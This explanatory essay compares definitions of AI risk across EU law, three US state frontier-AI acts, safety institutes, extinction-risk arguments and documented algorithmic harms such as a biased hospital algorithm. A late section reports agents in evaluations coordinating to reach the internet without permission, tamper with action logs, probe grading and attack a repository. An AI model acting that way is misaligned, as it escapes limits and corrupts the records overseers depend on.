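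The Code is voluntary, and developers can prove their compliance with the Act in other ways. Meta refused to sign. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, nevertheless thought that the safety chapter might become a minimum standard and influence expectations outside Europe. The Code has already shown, at least on paper, what a public definition can do. Because OpenAI signed it, the company now has to assess harmful manipulation in Europe, a risk much like the persuasion it had just stopped tracking.

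### Catastrophic risk in three American states

American state legislators began with the scale of harm. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder, assault, extortion or theft.

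The New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) contain the same definition almost word for word. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026 and complained, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026), that Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concluded that the three states had in effect created a national standard, since developers will offer their frontier models in those states and everywhere else.

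All three acts apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, and they place most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks too. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the act covers, but the act does not require it to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

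The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test of this drafting. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California within 15 days and to Illinois within 72 hours, once those duties apply. A loss of control qualifies only if it causes death or bodily injury, and other harm qualifies only if a catastrophic risk has come about. The remaining clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but it excludes tests designed to bring out such deception and requires evidence that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. The break-in happened during an evaluation, and under this wording a lawyer could argue that OpenAI had nothing to report. The definition of an incident looks too narrow if it leaves the duty to report in doubt.

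### A hiring tool that wrongly rejects 200,000 people

Suppose a software firm builds a recruitment tool on a leading general-purpose model and sells it to thousands of employers. Over two years, the tool rejects 200,000 qualified applicants, a disproportionate number of them women over fifty. Whether this harm counts as a technological risk depends on the definition used.

| Definition | Does it cover the case? | Reason |
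|---|---|---|
| Risk (EU AI Act) | Yes | Any harm counts, according to its probability and severity |
| High-risk use (EU AI Act) | Yes | Recruitment is on the list of high-risk uses |
| Serious incident (EU AI Act) | Yes, if the rejections broke equality law | Breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights count |
| Systemic risk (EU AI Act) | Probably not | Weaker models make the same mistakes, so the risk is not specific to the most capable |
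| Four named risks (Code of Practice) | No | Discrimination is only an example for developers to consider |
| Catastrophic risk (California, New York, Illinois) | No | No deaths or injuries, no loss of property and none of the three kinds of conduct |
| Thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | No | None has a threshold for discrimination |

European officials read the recruitment category broadly. The European Commission's *Employment* page warns that such systems may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination, and gives automated job matching and ranking as an example. The firm could not avoid the high-risk class by having a recruiter approve each rejection. *Employment Spotlight*, McCann FitzGerald's note on the Commission's draft guidelines, points out that human involvement alone does not take a tool out of that class.

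The pattern of the errors also matters. If the tool rejected qualified people at random, it might not break any equality law, and the 200,000 rejections might not count as a serious incident.

The American result does not depend on the amount of money lost. An average wage loss of $5,000 per applicant would total $1 billion, and the real losses would probably be larger. But wages from a job that somebody never got are unlikely to count as property. Even if a court counted them, the tool did not build a weapon, commit a listed crime or escape anyone's control, and thousands of separate hiring decisions are not a single incident. Fifty-one deaths in a single incident would count if one of those three kinds of conduct had caused them.

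American legislators did not write these acts to deal with discrimination, which other laws forbid. Since January 2026, for example, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. The catastrophic-risk acts require developers to assess a model before releasing it. Under discrimination law, somebody usually has to suspect unfair treatment after the event and complain, which is hard because a rejected applicant seldom sees the other 199,999 cases.

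### Company thresholds and the Illinois audit

Public authorities have taken over less of the work of defining risk than their statutes suggest. In all three states, legislators fixed what counts as a catastrophe, but each large developer defines the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could cause one. In New York, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* requires the developer to describe how it handles "defining and assessing" its own thresholds. Developers who sign the European Code likewise write their own criteria for whether a systemic risk is acceptable, although they must justify them and give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework. A bill before the New York State Senate would require a state office to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks by July 2028.

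Illinois has added an outside check by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted material, though the developer may require that it be read on the premises and may restrict note-taking. The report must cover any material deviations from the act's requirements, the developer's internal controls and the auditor's own conflicts of interest. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) found no equivalent in California or New York law. California's legislators considered an audit duty that would have begun in 2030 but left it out of the final act.

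These rules are stricter than companies' own arrangements. Anthropic's choice of its business partner Accenture would at least raise a question under the rule on financial interests. But the auditor checks whether the company has met the act's requirements, which include following its own framework, so a company that sets a threshold too high can pass by keeping to it. The penalties are also small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The larger sum is 0.6% of the minimum revenue at which the audit rule applies to a developer.

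### What the institutes do, and how governments changed their remits

Safety institutes test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, which an audit of paperwork cannot establish. The British government founded the first in 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute. Companies give its staff access to models, often before release. The staff test how far a model can help with laboratory work, whether it can break into simulated computer networks, and how easily they can get past its safeguards. They share their findings with the company and with ministers, and publish some of them. They also build testing software for others to use. Few other bodies have both the technical skill and the access to secret intelligence to assess dangerous capabilities, which is a strong argument for keeping this work inside government. But the institute relies on companies' agreement, and cannot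 order them to hand over a model or stop a release.

The institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when the government renamed it. The government announced at the same time that the institute would concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

The American institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also told it to assess the AI systems of foreign adversaries and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The center kept its role in voluntary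 testing, but it lost "safety" from its name and gained a commercial aim.

A month later the White House published an AI action plan that instructed NIST to revise its risk management framework, a voluntary guide from 2023 that many American organisations use, by removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The stated aim was to protect free speech and keep ideological bias out of AI, and no new measurement of the harm from misinformation prompted the change.

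The closest thing to a shared international account is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also chaired one of the groups that wrote the European Code. About 30 countries nominated experts to advise on the report, but its writers control the content and do not recommend policies. They sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. In the first full edition, published in January 2025, malfunctions included bias, so the hiring tool would have fit there. Systemic risks were the broad effects of widespread use, such as those on jobs, privacy and the environment. That meaning is nearly the opposite of the EU's, which focuses on what only the most capable models can do. The second edition, published in February 2026, covered only "emerging risks" at the frontier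 of AI capabilities, and bias no longer had a separate section.

### Political interest, access and the reply

Critics of public authority can point out that two governments narrowed the work of their institutes within four months of each other, and that neither cited evidence that the neglected harms had shrunk. The American state acts also exclude any risk from lawful activity of the federal government. State legislators may have had little choice, because federal law limits their power over federal agencies, but their definitions of catastrophe still leave out the lawful activity of one of the most powerful users of AI.

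The other half of the objection is that institutes depend on developers for access. An institute that tests by invitation has reason to avoid offending developers, and may see only the models and versions they choose to show. Developers also hire from the same small group of specialists, usually at higher salaries. A state that knows only what companies tell it may end up making their definitions of risk official.

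Defenders can reply that decisions made out of political interest are public and can be reversed. The British government announced what its institute would stop doing, and a later government can restore that work. Discrimination remained unlawful throughout, and the courts still hear claims about it. Several authorities also act at once, so harmful manipulation remains on the European list whatever NIST removes from its guide. A legislature can also make voluntary access mandatory, as Illinois has done for its auditors.

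This reply works well for statutes and less well for institutes. A minister can change an institute's remit with an announcement, and few voters will choose a party because of which tests the institute runs. Having several authorities also gives less protection when they copy one another. The hiring tool, for example, falls outside the California, New York and Illinois acts for the same reasons.

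### The White House accord and European enforcement

Federal AI policy in the United States still depends on companies' consent. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding" and promised to appoint someone to oversee it. A company could bring in an auditor much sooner under the accord than under the Illinois act, but it could also dismiss the auditor without breaking the law.

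The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties on their providers began. Under the AI Act it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a provider to reduce a systemic risk. It can also order a provider to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change a fine. These powers are too new for the court to have ruled on them. Providers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply.

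The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July that European legislators presented as a simplification, postponed the rules on high-risk uses. Those for recruitment and similar uses now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2028. The Commission can already fine a developer that neglects the risk of biological weapons, but the firm that sells the hiring tool has another year before the high-risk duties apply to it.

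## The case for putting catastrophic risks first

Researchers on catastrophic risk would put the most severe risks first on principle, as the European postponement did almost by accident. They argue that the danger of extinction or mass death should govern how a society defines the risks of AI, because nobody can undo such a harm or learn from it afterwards, and because defences take years to build.

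When a flawed hiring tool harms many people, a court can compensate them and the vendor can correct the next version, but neither is possible after human extinction. Campos and Schiff point out in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that extinction is unique and irreversible by definition, so funders who try to prevent it get little feedback on whether their methods work. Environmental campaigners can count animals or measure carbon dioxide, but nobody can count the extinctions that a safety project prevented.

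In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) responds to people who think dangerous AI is too far away to matter by arguing that safety mechanisms may take even longer to build than the technology. Biology gives a more concrete reason to prepare early. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. But a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person after another.

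These arguments apply fully only to extinction and a permanent loss of human control. An AI-assisted attack that killed 51 people could meet California's definition of a catastrophe, but investigators could still study it and legislators could still respond.

### Price's rule and two equal risks

The philosopher Huw Price (2023), a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone may ignore it.

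His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster seals, had argued for hours that the weather was too cold to launch. A NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. NASA's management later said it had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100.

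Suppose that a faulty medical program kills 1,000 people every year, and that another technology has a 1 in 8 million chance each year of killing all 8 billion people alive. The expected loss is 1,000 deaths a year in both cases, so the two risks are equal under the rule. Anyone who accepts the rule and thinks the medical program deserves attention must say the same of the other technology, however remote the disaster seems.

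Extinction researchers need the argument about learning to justify ranking extinction higher. Investigators can study the first year's deaths from the medical program, and if their corrections halve the toll every year, the program will kill fewer than 2,000 people in total. There are no deaths from the other technology to study. Suppose experts have misjudged it, and the true chance of disaster is a hundred times greater, at 1 in 80,000 a year. The expected loss is then 100,000 deaths a year, but there is still a nearly 99% chance that a thousand years will pass without the disaster, so experts would learn almost nothing about their mistake from a clean record. The loss from extinction is also larger than 8 billion lives for anyone who counts the people who would otherwise have been born later.

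The argument about learning has a drawback for those who use it. If nobody can observe whether the danger is growing, it is also hard to tell whether a safety measure has reduced it. A government with money for only one of the two problems might reasonably choose the medical program, whose results it can see.

Price suggests commercial aviation as a standard for AI. With roughly 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the risk is about 1 in 10 million per flight, which he calls a very crude upper bound on what people should accept for a threat to the species. Even a risk that small would mean 800 expected deaths each time somebody took it. The comparison also leaves open what corresponds to a flight. The total risk would depend heavily on whether the limit applied to each new model, each year or each experiment.

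Price was responding to a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about a future AI "doomsday" when AI was already causing harm. He argued that wrongly dismissing a danger to everyone is far worse than wrongly investigating it, so those who want to dismiss it bear the heavier burden of proof. He added that *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to meet that burden. But he also wanted researchers to study immediate and long-term risks together, and called the quarrel between the two camps an unnecessary distraction. His argument is a reason to recognise extinction as a risk, but by itself it does little to show how high that risk should rank.

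### How the community formed

Price advises people to listen to experts, "insofar as you can tell who they are". Experts on AI extinction are hard to identify because the people who study it largely built the field themselves.

Campos and Schiff trace the case for putting catastrophic risks first to 2000, when the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He first wanted to speed up the development of AI more capable than people, and the institute turned to the dangers of such AI in 2005. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the two groups' ideas to a wider public. Only a minority of either group had a background in technical AI research. Campos, one of the SaferAI graders, works on these risks, so the account is not hostile.

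Funding grew in 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute. The foundation Open Philanthropy began funding the field the next year and had granted $330 million by 2023. It gave $30 million to OpenAI, and people in the field still argue over whether that bought influence over safety or just helped a company build dangerous systems sooner. Dario Amodei led OpenAI's safety team before he left to start Anthropic. Many of the people who warned about advanced AI thus had close ties to the people building it, and some were building it themselves.

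Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe the AI safety field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. They examined how it forms through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. A student might join a reading group, follow the forums, take a job at an AI company and keep reading the community's papers. Members then spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, which gives the community lasting influence on public debate.

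In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 in prizes for six essays that might change its views on how soon advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Paying people to prove it wrong makes it more open than most funders, but it also chose the questions and judged the answers. The contest followed one run by the Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed until his exchange went bankrupt in 2022.

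Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has a team that brings more talent into work on global catastrophic risks, according to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a member of its staff. Much more money may become available. *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* includes an estimate, made before Anthropic sold shares to the public, that its co-founders' charitable pledges could be worth $37.8 billion, nearly ten times everything Coefficient Giving had ever given away. If those pledges funded research on the dangers of frontier AI, that research would depend partly on the share price of a company that builds it.

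Some critics object to the community's ideology as well as its funding. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues more mildly that by working outside universities, these researchers escaped academia's baggage but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. The field's forums, for example, lack formal peer review. None of this makes the warnings false, but it does make agreement within the group weaker evidence than agreement among specialists who reached their views separately.

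That is one reason the events of 2023 mattered. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had built his career outside this community, resigned from Google over his concerns about AI. Then the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside other large risks "such as pandemics and nuclear war". The heads of the leading AI companies and hundreds of professors signed it. The statement was easier to sign because it gave no probability, mechanism or timetable. By using the word "alongside", it also claimed less than many of its supporters believed. But it placed extinction from AI among the risks that governments already prepared for, and a few months later the British government invited other countries to a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

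### The warning of September 2026

The 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues is far more specific. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki (OpenAI's chief scientist), Jack Clark (a co-founder of Anthropic) and Eric Horvitz (Microsoft's chief scientific officer). The company scientists signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek press report. In 2009 Horvitz, then president of the main American association of AI researchers, had convened a panel that was sceptical about the same danger.

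The danger is an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do AI research, build better successors and so compress years of progress into months or less. Whether better software alone can cause this depends largely on the returns to research effort, *r*, which is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time the total research effort behind it doubles.

Once AI systems do all the research, more efficient software also adds researchers, because the same computers can run more copies of them. If *r* is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the workforce, and progress slows. If it is exactly 1, the pace stays the same, and if it is above 1, progress speeds up. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of past progress that put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed in that range and no other obstacle appeared, progress would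 become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

They acknowledge that training a model can take three months or more, that some tasks may resist automation, and that if experiments must grow in step with the largest models, the available data suggest software alone could not set off an explosion. CSET adds that experts who disagree about the explosion make different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data may not settle the dispute, and that an explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

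Chan and colleagues conclude that governments must prepare before the evidence is complete, because an explosion in AI capabilities would outrun normal policymaking. According to GovAI's summary, they want companies to report how much of their research AI systems do, and governments to consider a speed limit on new capabilities and the power to shut down dangerous experiments. This would change what counts as a sign of danger, because officials would respond to the level of automation inside a company before anyone had been harmed.

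Scientists who ask for supervision of their own employers are more credible than those who ask for supervision of a rival. But much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic, for example, reports that AI systems did 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

The best-known opponents of this way of defining AI risk are two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In their July 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can defend a probability by counting similar past events, by deducing it from a well-tested theory, or by reporting a personal judgement. Nobody has a record of comparable extinctions or a well-tested theory that would give the probability of one. That leaves judgement, and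 they think putting a number on it makes speculation look like measurement.

Price replies that risk managers often work with imprecise and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. The *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either. This is a good defence of acting without a reliable number, though those engineers understood the seals far better than anyone yet understands a machine cleverer than its makers. Price's answer to "Pascal's mugging", the worry that his rule would forbid almost anything if somebody imagined a big enough disaster, is weaker. He says that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny, but Narayanan and Kapoor distrust those numbers. Their objection applies less to the warning of 2026, because its readers can dispute *r* or the supply of computing power without first agreeing on a probability of extinction.

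*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published through Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity, a technology that changed the world slowly. After a method is invented, companies must turn it into useful products, and other people must change their work and rules to suit, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades. They describe what they consider the median outcome and give no probabilities. They recommend resilience, meaning a society that can absorb shocks from many sources, and warn that drastic measures against uncontrollable AI would make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

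They do not dismiss the danger. Narayanan told Persuasion in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* that existential threats are a valid concern and that he is glad people study them. They also do not argue against regulation in general. The legal review site Jotwell notes that their argument does not extend to laws against the harms of existing systems.

One reply is that someone can accept that AI will most likely resemble electricity and still hold that a small chance of something much worse should govern policy. Price's rule is about that small chance, which a description of the most likely future does not remove. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, makes the related point that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first without this showing that it belongs with earlier technologies.

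Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that caution also carries a small chance of disaster. A government with extraordinary powers over software may abuse them or weaken the people who defend computer networks. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the drawbacks of such powers in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), though they admit that governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience. If both policies carry unlikely but terrible risks, Price's rule applies to both and no longer automatically favours one side.

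The two camps have moved closer on one question. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that his framework holds unless some discontinuity occurs, such as AI that improves itself. Chan and colleagues accept that experiments, supply chains and regulation may slow the effects of even a superhuman system. The two sides still disagree, largely about whether such a discontinuity is close and how much to spend before anyone knows.

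### What the incidents of 2026 add

Until this year, the evidence for loss of control came mostly from controlled tests and argument. Before the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI had given about 1,200 agents cyber tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents set up a message board, reached the internet without permission and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, add that hundreds of agents tried to find out how the test was graded, and that OpenAI's agents also attacked a software repository.

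These events confirm that agents may cooperate to escape their limits without anyone asking them to, which is one step in the catastrophic argument, but they do not confirm the later steps. As far as anyone can tell, the agents were pursuing a better grade, and they did not stay beyond their operators' reach. Nobody can calculate from a few such cases how often an escape would become permanent. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a survey from November, still describes real-world exposure to catastrophic risk as limited, with evidence mainly from tests and expert assessment, but describes the evidence for cyberattacks and fraud as strong.

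Kapoor and Narayanan present their reading as a middle ground between AI safety researchers, who mostly see a crisis of alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), and security specialists, who see a company that neglected ordinary precautions. A year earlier, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they had explained why it was so hard to find a middle ground with *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress. The July incident fits both the alignment and the security readings, since the agents were willing to break out and the barriers were weak. Better barriers would probably have held these agents, but the incident doesn't show whether they would hold much more capable ones.

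The incidents also weaken the claim that people cannot learn about this danger by trial and error. If control fails in small ways before it fails completely, companies and governments will get warnings. Researchers on catastrophic risk can reply that warnings help only if people act on them. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, warned his managers in writing about the seals six months before *Challenger*'s last flight.

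## The case for starting from harms already documented

Researchers in AI ethics also say their warnings have been ignored, but those warnings mostly concern people whom AI systems have already harmed. They argue that these harms are happening now and that investigators can measure them in systems already in use. In their view, people who leave these harms out of a definition of risk are deciding whose suffering counts.

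In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 2,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the costs of ever larger language models. The linguist Emily Bender had written that paper with the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, among others. They objected to the letter in a reply published through DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru had founded after leaving Google.

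They supported some of the letter's proposals, such as marking synthetic media so people can recognise it. But they objected that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. Mitchell, who then worked at Hugging Face, was blunter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

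They also disagreed with the letter about responsibility. They argued that its writers, by warning of "powerful digital minds", credited software with agency that belongs to the companies building it. They wanted those companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products produce. Like Beck, they distinguished the people who make decisions from the people affected by them, and wrote that migrants at automated borders, workers traumatised by filtering toxic output and artists whose work companies had taken should have a say.

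DAIR also claimed that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, but offered no measurement of the effect. The rest of the case doesn't depend on this claim, since someone wrongly refused medical care by a system deserves attention whether or not anyone worries about extinction.

Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) give a philosophical reason to care about who bears a risk as well as how large it is. They argue that someone who depends on other people's decisions about an AI system, but has no part in making them, is in danger of domination even if no injury follows. In a similar way, a reckless driver who hits nobody has still wronged the people he endangered. A definition of risk that counts only deaths or financial losses leaves out the danger of domination.

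### Five kinds of harm

In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) tried to combine the field's many lists of harms. They searched a library of computing research, followed citations and added reports from outside academia, collecting 172 sources. Two researchers recorded every harm the sources described and stopped adding papers when no new kinds of harm appeared. They sorted the harms under five headings.

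| Kind of harm | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | A system demeans, stereotypes or erases a group | Image searches for "CEO" that show few women |
| Allocative | A system distributes opportunities or resources unfairly | Advertisements for well-paid jobs that reach fewer women |
| Quality of service | A system works worse for some people | Face recognition that fails more often on Black faces |
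| Interpersonal | People use a system to hurt others | Sharing explicit images without consent |
| Social system | A system damages society more widely | Entrenching economic inequality |

Most of these harms would fall outside the developers' thresholds and the American definitions of catastrophe. But Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that any taxonomy directs attention to some issues over others. Theirs has no heading about mass death, and two of its five headings were partly built into the method, because the search terms included "allocative harm" and "representational harm". Eight of the eleven authors worked at Google, so a developer's staff helped to write this list too.

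### Audits, testimony and records

The field's evidence mostly describes how systems in use affect people. In an audit, an investigator gives a system controlled inputs and compares the results. For a 2018 study, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran photographs of members of parliament through commercial software that guessed a person's gender. The worst product misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while no product misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The study required no access to the companies' code. Such audits can show that a disparity exists but seldom explain why.

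Testimony can reveal a harm that nobody has thought to measure. Just Tech's *Interrogative Reasoning and the Problem with the Human in the Loop* argues that the people closest to a harm often recognise it first, and that others dismiss their accounts as anecdotal or emotional until the harm is widespread. Testimony is weaker evidence of how common a harm is, because people can't report one they are unaware of.

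Administrative records, such as hospital files and insurance claims, do cover those people. Researchers can also use these records to compare thousands of cases, but the organisation under suspicion often controls access.

A capability test is meant to find the most a model could do, usually in a laboratory and ideally before release. It can reveal a danger before anybody is hurt, which an audit of a system in use cannot. But it reveals little about harms that come from the setting, because the same software can be harmless in one institution and discriminatory in another.

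### A health algorithm that measured need by cost

In the classic example, from October 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues reported in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* on software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. They used records from one large hospital for 2013 to 2015, covering 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

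Patients with complex illnesses could join a programme that gave them dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places were expensive, so the hospital used a score to help choose patients. The software automatically selected those with scores in the top 3% and referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who could enrol them.

The software's score was a prediction of how much each patient's care would cost the following year, based on a year of insurance claims that included diagnoses, prescriptions and costs but not race. The hospital treated this prediction as a measure of need, which was reasonable because sick people's care usually costs more and the programme was partly meant to save money.

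Spending on Black patients averages $1,801 a year less than spending on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes. Because of this gap in spending, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

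Two obvious checks would have missed this. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar median costs ($5,147 and $4,995), so the prediction was accurate for both groups. Black patients made up 17.7% of those selected automatically but only about 12% of the sample, so a headcount might have suggested that the software favoured them. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used tools of this type, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost, so the industry was checking the software against the same definition that caused the problem.

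Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. People usually quote the higher figure, but calculating it requires knowing how ill patients turned out to be, which no hospital knows in advance.

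A second experiment gives a better idea of what a hospital could achieve. The researchers trained three new algorithms on the same data, changing only what each predicted, and compared the 3% of patients each ranked highest.

| What the algorithm predicts | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
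| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Of 1,000 places in the programme, 141 would go to Black patients under the first definition and 267 under the last. The cost algorithm is better at finding expensive patients, so a hospital that mainly wants to save money has some reason to prefer it. More accurate prediction cannot settle which definition to use, because that depends on what the hospital decides the programme is for.

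Doctors did little to correct the error. Of the patients who joined, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores.

The manufacturer responded well at first. It repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It worked with the researchers to test a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The paper describes a plan to put improvements into a later version, so the 84% reduction was measured in a test, not in hospitals.

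The paper doesn't name the product, but Science News' *Bias in a common health care algorithm disproportionately hurts black patients* identified it as Impact Pro, owned by UnitedHealth's Optum business. New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth almost immediately. Fox 5 New York's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* quotes their demand that the company show that the software was not discriminatory or stop using it. UnitedHealth defended the product, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). In 2020 Congress asked a federal health agency to review the use of race and ethnicity in medical algorithms, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*.

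The discovery was partly luck. Obermeyer's team was working on another project with the hospital when it realised that the data behind the software were on the hospital's servers. No patient could have noticed the problem, because patients don't see the scores of others who are less ill. They were in much the same position as the nursing mother in Munich whom Beck describes, who could not detect the pesticide in her milk.

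### Lawsuits and inquiries since 2025

UnitedHealth faces similar questions about newer software, an algorithm named nH Predict. Families of former patients sued in 2023, alleging that the company had used it to cut off nursing care for elderly people. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of their claims, because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the families pursue claims that the company had broken its contracts. UnitedHealth says that the tool guides staff and does not decide coverage.

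A Senate subcommittee had already examined the company's records and reported in 2024 that the company refused 22.7% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2022, up from 10.9% in 2020. The rise coincided with more automation, which does not prove that automation caused it. In October 2025, even the senior Democrat on this investigative subcommittee could say only that staff may have been under pressure to follow a machine's recommendations (Blumenthal, 2025, *Letter from Ranking Member Blumenthal to UHC*).

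The imaginary hiring tool that rejected 200,000 people has a real counterpart. Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's software turned him down for more than 100 jobs. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let his age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. Workday denies discriminating, and the ruling did not decide whether it had. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period concerned, which gives some idea of how many people one biased product could affect.

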